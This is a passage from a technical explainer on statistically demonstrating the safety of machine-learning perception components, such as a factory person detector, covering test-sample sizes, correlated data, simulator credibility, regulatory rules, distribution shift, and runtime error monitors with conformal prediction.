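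Failures also weigh heavily in this method. Suppose the detector misses one entry, and the assessor cannot rule out that a good detector would miss as few as one in 10¹⁵. A detector that good would almost never miss, so the miss counts heavily against the claim. Zhao and colleagues' formula then requires about 21 million tests, compared with 4.7 million under the ordinary rule. If there is evidence that no detector of this kind can do better than one miss in 10⁹, the number falls to 7.7 million.

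Assessors can also use the method when conditions change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and its maker wants to introduce it in another. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the car needs another 19 million clean miles if the assessor is 99 percent confident that it will be at least as safe in the new city, and 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent confident. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) analyzed a car that moves from winter to summer traffic. They found that if the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is no less safe in summer, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

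### Testing rare cases more often

Most entries are easy for the detector, so most random tests reveal little. In *importance sampling*, testers deliberately include more of the difficult cases and then weight each result by how common the case is in reality:

weight = share of such cases in real use / share of such cases in the test

Suppose that the worker is hidden behind a box in one entry in 1,000, and that testers hide the worker in half of their test entries. Each miss of a hidden worker has a weight of 0.002, while each miss of a fully visible worker has a weight of about 2. If the detector never missed a visible worker, its overall miss rate would stay below one in a million as long as it missed fewer than one hidden worker in 1,000. The manufacturer could show that with 2,995 tests of hidden workers without a miss.

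To make this saving, testers need evidence from outside the tests that the detector practically never misses a visible worker, because showing this by testing would again take about 3 million entries. They also need to know how common the difficult cases are, which the tests do not establish. If workers carry boxes in one entry in 100, the real risk from hidden workers is ten times the calculated risk. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that methods of this kind typically require detailed data or validated models. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that developers usually have to study the causes of failures as well as their rate, because failures are not equally likely for all inputs.

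### Relying less on the learned part

Designers can also build the system so that the learned component does not need such a low failure rate. Pai considers a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a "no entry" sign. The pilots remain the main protection, so he classifies a lost warning as a minor failure and derives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs. If that is the limit per sign, about 15,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show that the system meets it.

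A runtime monitor that catches some of a data-driven component's misses allows that component a higher miss rate. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a car that may miss at most 0.2 percent of stop signs without a warning. They reserve 0.05 percentage points for situations outside the operating domain, which leaves about 0.15 percent for ordinary misses. They then add a monitor that catches 85 of 200 misses in a test, or 42.5 percent. At their chosen confidence level of 99.99 percent, this result only supports the claim that the monitor catches at least 30 percent of misses, which raises the component's allowed miss rate from about 0.15 to 0.21 percent.

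A conventional second channel can reduce the burden much further if it is simple enough that it may have no design faults at all. The arithmetic for this arrangement, which *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes, is

P(both fail) ≤ P(learned detector misses) × P(second channel has a design fault)

Engineers may multiply the two probabilities here because whether the second channel contains a fault does not depend on who enters the cell. Suppose the manufacturer adds a light barrier close to the arm, and inspection and proof leave a 1 percent doubt about its design. The detector can then be allowed to miss one entry in 10,000, and demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 tests without a miss instead of 3 million. Random hardware failures of the barrier need a separate calculation. The 1 percent also differs from a failure rate because a design fault would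 be present in every cell with that barrier, and workers in all of them may depend on the detector alone.

### How testers overstate their confidence

All these calculations require independent tests, and images of the same person are not independent. Suppose testers have 3,000 frames of 30 people, 100 frames each, and the correlation between results for the same person is 0.2. Statisticians divide the number of frames by the *design effect*:

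1 + (100 − 1) × 0.2 = 20.8

The 3,000 frames therefore carry about as much information as 144 independent tests. If the detector makes no mistakes, the testers can claim a miss rate below about 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. More frames of the same people would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 150 independent tests. To get the equivalent of 2,995 independent tests with 100 frames per person, the testers would need 623 people.

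This conversion is approximate. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so they have to take it from earlier data or assume a high value. If the detector either always or never recognises a given person, testing 30 people without a miss shows only that it fails for fewer than 9.5 percent of people. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

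Developers also weaken a test by using it again. Suppose a detector misses three of 2,995 entries. The developer adds those three to the training data, retrains the model and passes the repeated test. The model may have learned only those three entries and be no safer in the many similar situations outside the test set. Fresh test data for every attempt would prevent this, but repeated attempts would still raise the chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits 14 different detectors, each exactly at the limit, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one passes a test designed to reject 95 percent of such detectors.

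Wrong labels have a large effect when the allowed failure rate is low. In Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign example, a detector tested on 100,000 images of stop signs must miss fewer than 149 to meet the 0.2 percent limit. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64, because they assume that every wrong label conceals a miss. This assumption is pessimistic but not absurd, since the person labelling an image may also miss a worker whom the detector cannot see behind a box. For the person detector, one such labelling error per million entries would use up the entire allowed failure rate.

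Choosing detection thresholds after seeing the results can be just as misleading. Suppose the detector scores each entry and stops the arm if the score is above a threshold. If the developer sets a single threshold just below the lowest score among 2,995 test entries, the detector has no misses, and the zero-failure rule happens to remain valid. But if the developer sets a separate threshold this way for each of ten lighting conditions, with about 300 entries each, the expected miss rate is about one in 300. The developer could still truthfully report no misses in 2,995 tests. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing the thresholds on one set of entries and testing on another.

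The required confidence level also has to stay fixed. With one miss in 2,995 tests, a manufacturer can claim a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 with only 80 percent confidence. It can report that confidence level but cannot adopt it as the new requirement.

Counting false alarms and misses together as failures can give an assessor more confidence than the full facts justify, even though testers might expect it only to make the system look worse. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor in a driverless car that makes one error after a long clean run. If testers record only that an error occurred, enough further clean operation restores the assessor's 95 percent confidence. If they record that the error was a false alarm, and the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor practically never gives one, no amount of clean operation restores it. This extreme result disappears if the assessor has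 evidence for a minimum rate of each kind of error, but testers can use such evidence only if they record the two kinds separately.

### The RoMA and gRoMA proposal

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then tests whether the system meets that failure limit. Developers therefore could not choose their own pass mark, which providers of general-purpose models can do under the EU's Code of Practice.

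The second stage uses a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which does not require access to the inside of the model:

1. Testers take one input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and create many random variations of it within the permitted range.
2. They run the model on each variation and record the highest confidence it assigns to any wrong answer.
3. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If not, they try to transform the scores so that they do.
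4. They use the fitted curve to calculate how often a random variation would push a wrong answer above a set threshold.

An extension, gRoMA, applies this procedure to a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies the generalisation bound for a single model, limits the error of this average. However, gRoMA includes only inputs that the model classifies correctly when undisturbed, so if a detector misses a quarter of pedestrians in undisturbed images, those misses do not affect the score.

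In an earlier study that Levy and Perl cite, researchers compared RoMA with exact counts for the small ACAS Xu networks. The results differed by less than 1 percent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and failed to finish within a day on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate moderate failure rates, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate very low ones. Levy and Perl appear to measure differences in percentage points, because in a similar comparison for text they describe the difference between 94.44 and 94.61 percent as 0.17 percent. An error of one percentage point is 10 million times as large as a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹.

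They choose that limit for their case study, an automatic emergency braking system. They divide the permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The case study is a proof of concept and contains no measured failure rates. It also compares a failure probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour of operation, although a camera may take 100,000 images in an hour.

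Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years to process at a billion images per second. The zero-failure rule would still require 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

RoMA can estimate very small probabilities from few samples because it assumes a normal distribution. If the wrong-answer scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts the chance of exceeding it at about 10⁻⁹. But 1,000 samples provide almost no evidence about scores that far from the average. If one variation in 100,000 triggers a completely different response, there is a 99 percent chance that none of the samples includes it.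 Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to a false certificate.

The scores often failed the normality check for language models given text with random typing errors. When scores fail, Levy and Perl suggest that the developer either restrict the certificate to a narrower range of disturbances for which the scores are normal, or count every case exactly, which is impractical for large networks. In the text comparison, the estimates were accurate even without normality, but Levy and Perl do not consider that enough for a formal guarantee.

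They also exclude deliberate attacks, because RoMA treats failures as random events, as engineers do in aviation. This is reasonable for glare on a camera lens, but a RoMA certificate for a chatbot's filter could cover typing errors and not jailbreaks.

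## Whether test data and simulations represent real operation

The zero-failure rule works only if the tested entries are a random sample of real ones. Suppose the person detector passes 3 million tests without a miss, but every recording comes from the day shift, and 30 percent of entries happen at night. The tests put an upper bound of about one in a million on the daytime miss rate, but no bound on the rate at night. The detector could miss every nighttime entry, or 30 percent of all entries, and still pass these tests, even with another 3 million day-shift recordings.

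### From the operating domain to a test set

Developers start by describing the operating domain as a list of dimensions with permitted values. Kurzidem and colleagues sorted theirs into the environment (such as light and dust), things that move (people, vehicles and carried objects) and the scenery (layout, background and shadows). They set limits for each item and stated the assumptions behind them. The item on human movement, for example, covers arms and legs moving at up to 2 metres per second. A worker who stumbles and throws out an arm faster than that is outside the domain, so the test data need not include this case, but the manufacturer still has to explain what protects the worker.

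For the person detector, four of the dimensions might look like this:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Lighting | full light, half the lamps out, low sun through a door, forklift headlights, emergency lighting |
| Clothing | overalls, high-visibility vest, dark winter coat, white disposable suit, fire suit |
| Posture | upright, bending, kneeling, sitting, lying |
| Occlusion | nothing hidden, legs hidden, upper body behind a box, only an arm visible |

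These values form 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 combinations. Adding five directions of approach and five body sizes raises the number to 12,500. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000 separately for each combination, testers would need about 37 million tests without a miss.

A common shortcut is to cover every pair of values instead of every combination. Twenty-five well-chosen entries are enough to cover every pair, even with all six dimensions. But lighting, clothing and posture alone have 125 three-way combinations, and 25 entries include only a fifth of them. If the detector fails only for kneeling workers in dark coats under emergency lighting, the pairwise set will probably not reveal it.

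The list determines what data the developer has to collect. Conditions must vary independently of one another and of the people in the recordings. If the same tall man wears the fire suit every time, nobody can tell whether the detector can detect people in fire suits or just him. Kurzidem and colleagues warn of a similar problem in training data, where a model may learn to judge brightness if all the good examples come from bright daytime scenes and all the bad ones from the night.

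Labellers need written rules before they start, for instance on whether an arm reaching into the cell counts as a person. They also need a source of information other than the image being labelled, such as a counter at the door or a camera at another angle, because they may overlook the same hidden workers that the detector misses.

Testers should check both that the test data cover every listed combination and that the list covers real operation. They can do the first by counting the test entries for each combination. For the second, they can take a random sample of real entries from the factory and see whether each one fits a combination on the list. If all 1,000 entries in a sample fit, up to 0.3 percent of real entries could still fall outside the list, at 95 percent confidence. That is 3,000 times the detector's permitted miss rate, so the manufacturer needs either far more observation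 or a second safeguard for unlisted situations.

Finally, the developer sets aside an independent test set, which should contain only people, days and rooms that are absent from the training data. Splitting the frames at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test, because neighbouring frames are almost identical at 30 frames per second. Kurzidem and colleagues used their growing set of difficult scenes to compare algorithms. This is a sensible way to develop a detector, but such a set cannot also serve as the final test.

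### Completeness and representativeness

Data are *complete* if every relevant condition occurs in them, and *representative* if the conditions occur as often as in use. A data set of ordinary size is rarely both. In a random sample of 10,000 real entries, a condition that affects one entry in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of not occurring. A set that contains every condition in equal numbers is complete but not representative. If half the people in the test crouch, the detector from the earlier shelf example, which misses one crouching person in five, misses 10 percent of people in the test but only 0.3 percent in the factory.

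Data must be representative to support a claim about how often something fails, and complete to support a claim that the person detector works in every listed condition. Training also needs complete data, because a model cannot learn from cases that are left out. The detector's safety claim needs data that are both representative and complete, since it combines a failure rate per hour with a list of lighting, clothing, postures and layouts. The manufacturer can test each condition separately, then weight the results by how often each condition is observed in the factory, as in importance sampling.

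### What EASA's MLEAP project tried

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting its learning-assurance objectives. The contractors were Airbus Protect, a consultancy owned by Airbus; LNE, France's national testing laboratory; and Numalis, which sells software for verifying neural networks. They finished in May 2024. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, summarise the findings, and EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the full report. The project worked on three applications:

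| Application | Target | Some of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions | At most 10 percent of words wrong, whatever the noise, accent or speed | Seven speech models compared on several data sets; speaking time counted by gender and by role |
| Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft | 95 percent accuracy | A search for wrong labels; detectors trained with and without artificially varied images |
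| Neural networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu | Complete agreement with the original tables | Distribution of the data along each input; two remedies for unbalanced data |

The team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for assessing data quality. It tried the promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger, well-known ones, and finally on the aviation data. One method compresses each item to a few numbers so that gaps in the data show up in a plot. Another, neuron coverage, measures how much of the network the test data activate. A third uses entropy, a measure of how evenly data are spread over categories.

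Entropy, which is highest when all categories are equally common, shows why such measures need interpretation. A test set in which half the people crouch has an entropy of 1 bit, while one in which 1 percent crouch, as in the factory, has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The first set is better for finding out whether the detector works on crouching people, but worse for estimating the overall miss rate. An assessor cannot determine from the entropy score which set a claim requires.

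Galibert and colleagues reached much the same view of the whole field. Almost no tools measure completeness or representativeness directly, and every method they tested gave fuzzy information that experts had to interpret. They dismissed few methods but found none sufficient by itself. Methods for classification were reasonably well developed. Those for transcription were much less so, and analysing numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. A basic obstacle, they note, is that estimating completeness or representativeness objectively requires knowing the full range and distribution of what happens in reality.

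The team found that theoretical bounds on generalisation could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones, which agrees with the earlier calculation for a network with a million parameters. Neither of the two remedies for unbalanced ACAS Xu data clearly improved generalisation. The team also questioned what a target like 95 percent accuracy means without knowing how the errors are distributed. If dents are far more common than lightning-strike damage, a damage detector could reach the target while missing most of the lightning-strike damage.

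Galibert and colleagues compared three families of methods for assessing robustness. They judged statistical tests suitable for measuring how stable a model's results are, and formal proofs suitable for showing which outputs it can reach, though mostly only around individual inputs. They would consider field trials and benchmarks mainly for low-criticality applications. Numalis has a commercial interest in their assessment of formal proofs, but the limits they state for these proofs match the results of the verification competitions.

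An applicant can use the project's grid for choosing data-quality methods and its checklist for each stage of development. Under the proposed process, developers return to the data when a model misses its target and repeat the checks when the requirements for the whole system change. The project does not give authorities a score above which data are good enough. The applicant has to justify its balance between rare and common cases, and EASA does not have to follow the contractors' recommendations.

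### How a simulator earns credibility

Some situations are too dangerous, rare or expensive to stage. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) describes physical tests of driver-assistance systems as accurate but costly, slow and hard to extend to many situations. A simulator can run thousands of variations overnight, but its results count as evidence about the real system only if someone has compared them with how that system behaves.

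Engineers start checking a simulator against reality by staging a situation physically, reproducing it in the simulator and comparing measurements chosen in advance, such as the braking distance or the time until a stop command. They can validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, which helps to locate errors. Only a comparison of the whole system's behaviour shows whether small errors add up.

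A simulator can match the real miss rate without reproducing the same misses. Suppose testers stage 300 difficult entries with the person detector, and it misses 27 people in reality and 27 in the simulator, a rate of 9 percent in both. If only 12 of the misses occur in the same entries, the simulator has failed to reproduce 15 of the 27 real ones. These 15 matter most for a safety claim, because the simulated successes would have been falsely reassuring. A simulated failure is less of a problem, since engineers can check it physically.

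The mismatch then determines the safety margin. If real stop commands come 0.06 seconds later than simulated ones on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 seconds, a simulated time of 0.36 seconds leaves room for the average delay plus two standard deviations before the half-second limit. If the delays are normally distributed, about 2 percent of real stops would still be late. Reducing that to one in a million would require a simulated time of 0.25 seconds. Like a RoMA certificate, that figure depends on the far end of the normal curve.

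Engineers should also use the simulator only within the range where it agreed with physical tests. If they compared the two only in normal lighting, the simulator's results for emergency lighting are unchecked. This restricts the simulator most in dangerous situations, where engineers most want to use it. For the person detector, testers can get around this by switching off the arm and having volunteers fall onto mats in the real cell. Developers of driverless cars cannot run a similar test with a child running into traffic, so they have to use dummies, which are also imitations.

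In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested how well simulation predicts the real performance of robots that navigate indoors. They scanned a laboratory in three dimensions, built a virtual copy and ran nine navigation models in both. With the simulator settings from a research competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that simulated differences between models perfectly predicted real ones. Much of the mismatch arose because the models had learned to exploit a simulator flaw that let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas a real robot gets stuck. After the researchers adjusted the settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

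That is a large improvement, but only for comparing models. A simulator that overstated every model's success rate by 20 percentage points would have a perfect correlation but could not show that a particular robot meets a limit. A manufacturer that tunes its simulator in this way also has to confirm the agreement using physical runs it did not use for tuning.

Some simulations leave out the learned component. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a protocol for virtual crash-avoidance tests that allows simulation models to assume perfect perception. Such a test can show whether a car brakes correctly for a pedestrian it has detected, but not how often it fails to detect one.

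### Credibility under the UN driving rules

The UN's rules for automated driving, now numbered Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, make comparisons between simulated and real results part of the application. According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global text requires manufacturers to describe what their simulation tools can be used for, along with the tools' limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also document estimates of numerical error and explain where simulated results differ from real ones. rFpro, which sells driving simulation software, notes that the rules let manufacturers choose the method. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must also show that their track and road tests are credible.

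Under an earlier European Commission regulation for fully automated vehicles, assessors judge a simulation's credibility by five properties: what it can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much skill its users need, and whether it suits the assessment at hand. An accurate simulator can fail on the last property, for example if a manufacturer validated it for motorways and then used it for city streets.

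The guidance to the new UN rules is still a draft, which the World Forum may adopt in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The website also summarises wording that the European Commission proposed for the guidance in April 2026. Under that wording, manufacturers could judge the coverage of their tests by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, though the Commission acknowledges that none of these is enough alone. An authority could run its own confirmatory tests virtually, but would be expected to stay within what the simulation tools can handle.

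The proposal also says that, for the people in a test to be representative, users should have the range of skills and behaviour that the manufacturer can reasonably expect, so testing only with engineers would not be enough. For other road users, the data should cover a sufficiently broad range of behaviour. This breadth is completeness in the sense used above. It would support a claim that the car copes with cyclists who ignore a red light, but not an estimate of how often the car will hit one.

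The numerical expectations are modest. The Commission's wording encourages manufacturers to provide calculations for the number of participants they tested, but the revised passage on how a car falls back to a safe state no longer mentions numbers of users or statistical methods for choosing them. A separate workshop on virtual testing in vehicle rules, held in May 2026, had yet to settle how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Manufacturers will therefore have to propose how large a mismatch is acceptable, and each authority will have to judge the proposal.

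### How much accuracy a shift can cost

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how well results carry over to new data that are meant to be equivalent. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet ones. Models that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones, so an old test set can be a fair guide for choosing between models even when it overstates the accuracy of them all.

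The size of the loss depended heavily on how the researchers selected images. They had asked several people whether each photograph showed the object in question. Average accuracy fell by about 12 points when they chose images with roughly the same level of agreement as the original set, but rose by about 2 points when they chose the images with the highest agreement. All the images came from the same pool, so the selection rule alone caused the difference of about 14 points.

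Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then showed, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that the attempt to match the original set had introduced a bias. Because only a few people judged each photograph, some unclear ones got high agreement by luck. The new pool contained more unclear photographs than the original, so the chosen photographs were harder than their scores suggested. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

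Matching two data sets is also difficult for a person detector, although these percentages do not apply to it because it has a different task and far fewer categories. Experienced researchers copied a documented procedure and still produced a noticeably harder test. A manufacturer that records volunteers in a laboratory and describes them as typical factory workers has much less guidance for matching the two groups, and should test on recordings from the factory itself.

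### What detecting a shift tells an assessor

After deployment, engineers can compare recent images with the test images and calculate whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. A positive result means the test data no longer match the data in use, but it does not show whether the detector has become worse. If the factory paints its walls, every image changes, and the detector may work as well as before. When the factory moved its shelf, each image of a crouching worker still looked like those in the test set, but the miss rate rose sevenfold.

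A negative result is also weak evidence, especially from a small sample. Suppose the share of crouching workers doubles from 1 to 2 percent, which raises the miss rate from 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Engineers review 200 entries and raise an alarm if at least six people crouch. This rule gives a false alarm only 1.6 percent of the time when nothing has changed, but it detects the doubling only 21 percent of the time.

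The assessor's next step depends on the kind of shift. If only the mix of known conditions has changed, the manufacturer can recalculate the miss rate by reweighting its existing results for each condition to match the new proportions. If a new condition has appeared, such as a uniform that nobody tested, there are no results to reweight, so the manufacturer has to collect and label new entries. Until then, the worst-case rule counts every entry in the new uniform as a miss. Software that recognises unfamiliar images during operation can stop the arm in the meantime, provided it catches the cases where the detector fails.

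## Experiments on monitors that detect a model's errors

Suppose a detector misses 1 worker in 1,000. A runtime monitor catches 90 percent of these misses and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of all other entries. In 10,000 entries, the detector misses 10 workers and the monitor catches 9 of those misses. The monitor also stops the arm needlessly about 500 times, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are genuine. At 10 entries an hour, the arm stops needlessly about once every two hours.

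Engineers may have measured the 90 percent detection rate on artificial errors, such as by darkening images until the detector failed. If the monitor catches only half of 10 real misses, 5 remain instead of 1. The number of false alarms stays the same, so the people running the cell would notice no difference.

### How monitors decide when to raise an alarm

A *detector of unfamiliar inputs*, or out-of-distribution detector, compares each input with the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple one for a camera that finds runways. It measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. Other methods measure how far an image's *features*, the numbers the network computes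 just before its answer, are from those of the training images.

An *uncertainty estimate* usually comes from the model's output. A classifier gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest score is low. The scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they may not match how often the model is right. For example, a classifier could give "empty cell" a score of 0.99 when a worker in a white suit is standing against a white wall.

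Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that neither unusual features nor low scores are the same thing as an unfamiliar input. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn how dogs differ from cats, then tested whether its features would reveal pictures of dogs. The AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a more suspicious score than a familiar one, was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

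An *uncertainty wrapper* is a component outside the model that estimates the model's risk of error. Engineers choose measurable factors that affect input quality, such as lighting. A decision tree then uses these factors to divide the operating domain into areas, each with a similar error rate throughout, as *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes. A separate part estimates the probability that the input lies outside the operating domain. The wrapper then gives an upper bound on the probability of error at a stated confidence level, according to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022).

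Suppose testers have 2,995 entries in good light and 60 in poor light, and the detector misses nobody in either group. At 95 percent confidence, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1 percent in good light and 4.9 percent in poor light. The wrapper would warn in poor light even though the detector has never failed there, which is reasonable with so little evidence. But the wrapper gives every entry in a group the same bound, so a worker in a fire suit in good light also gets 0.1 percent unless someone included clothing as a factor.

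### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this procedure for a classifier:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α and set aside n labelled images that the model did not see in training.
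2. For each image, subtract the model's score for the correct answer from 1. The result is high when the model is badly wrong.
3. Sort these results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new image, include every answer that the model scores at 1 − q or higher.

With 19 images and an error rate of 10 percent, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th result is 0.70, the set includes every answer with a score of at least 0.30. If the model then scores a new image at 0.55 for "forklift", 0.35 for "person" and 0.10 for "empty", the set contains both "forklift" and "person". A monitor that stops the arm whenever the set contains "person" would stop it, although the model's best guess was "forklift".

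The set omits the right answer in at most 10 percent of cases on average, provided the new images come from the same distribution as the 19 earlier images. This limit holds for any model, but a bad model produces large sets, so the arm repeatedly stops when it doesn't need to.

The 10 percent limit applies to the average over all images, so if only one image in 100 shows a person, the set could leave out "person" every time and still stay well within the limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the sets can fail systematically for one group and be larger than necessary for another. Engineers can correct this for a large group that they name in advance, for instance by running the procedure on images of people only. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that they cannot get an exact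 guarantee for each individual case without assumptions about the distribution. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also derives a similar impossibility result. Almost every camera image is unique, so there are usually no earlier results for the same image.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all the sets of 19 images that engineers might have drawn. For the 19 they have, the monitor's true error rate has a 42 percent chance of being above 10 percent and an 8 percent chance of being above 20 percent. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, therefore propose a guarantee for the specific monitor that engineers have calibrated.

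A regulator needs this second kind of guarantee, because a factory installs one particular monitor. For an error rate of one in a million, the procedure needs at least 999,999 independent images of people, since the position in step 3 cannot be higher than n. Even with that many, there is a 37 percent chance that the resulting monitor's error rate exceeds the limit. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3 million images, the same number as under the zero-failure rule.

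### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often test a monitor by mixing two datasets, one familiar to the model and one unfamiliar, and measuring how well the monitor tells them apart. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examined whether success on this test predicts how many of the model's errors the monitor will catch. The study paired each of three image datasets with nine others, which contained unknown objects, altered images or deliberate attacks. It used two networks, for a total of 54 scenarios.

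The first experiment simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which was possible because the source of every image was known. In the scenarios with unknown objects, the network misclassified every unfamiliar image, so the detector should have done well. It still typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. In the scenarios with altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

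There is also no obvious point at which an altered image becomes unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened one set of photographs in three steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and then 38 percent. The images had clearly changed after the first step, but rejecting them all would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

The researchers also got different rankings of six real monitors when they scored them on catching errors than when they scored them on telling datasets apart. A monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but the dataset scores did not show this advantage. A buyer who wanted to catch as many errors as possible could have chosen the wrong monitor by relying on those scores.

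Detectors of unfamiliar images can rank differently depending on the images and the underlying model. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors on 17 collections of images, setting each detector to accept 95 percent of the familiar ones. Every detector then accepted more than 80 percent of the unfamiliar images for at least one collection. For bird photographs, the MaxLogit method accepted 2 percent and the MCM method 23 percent, but MCM did better on the standard ImageNet collection. Replacing the underlying model also changed which detector did best. De la Jara and colleagues recommend retesting the detector whenever the images or the model change.

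Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to measure in absolute terms how well advanced detectors recognise inputs from outside the operating domain, because nobody can sample everything outside it. They recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the calculation. Simple checks can be included. In their stop-sign example, half of the out-of-domain cases arise because the car has left Germany, and a position check catches 99 percent of those. The check therefore catches 49.5 percent of all out-of-domain cases, which raises the allowed miss rate of the sign detector from 0.21 to 0.25 percent.

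### Scoring a monitor on the whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring the danger a monitor removes, the danger that remains and the loss of normal operation. Dario and colleagues applied a version of these measures to their runway camera. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in training, and the camera's model made an error on 20.2 percent of the images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operating domain, another measured image properties, and a third examined the network's features. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last two are calculated from those three.

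| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Share of errors caught | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 20% | 19% |
| Network features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 48% | 39% |

The table shows that the three monitors together reject 41 percent of all images and catch 9.7 points of errors. Rejecting 41 percent at random would catch 8.2 points, and only the monitor of network features does much better than chance. The operating-domain check has a second purpose, however, since test results are not valid outside the domain even when the model is right. Dario and colleagues view the combination more favourably and conclude that the monitors complement one another, because together they catch nearly as many errors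 as the three catch separately. But they consider the loss of normal operation too high for safety-critical use.

### From an alarm to a prevented failure

An alarm is useful only if someone or something can still prevent the harm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of each run at regular checkpoints so that they could try different responses from the same moment. The robot could carry on or perform a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which it paused, released any object it held and pulled back. They made 128,340 restarts from these checkpoints across 1,562 runs, and used the run times to calculate the value of stopping and starting again.

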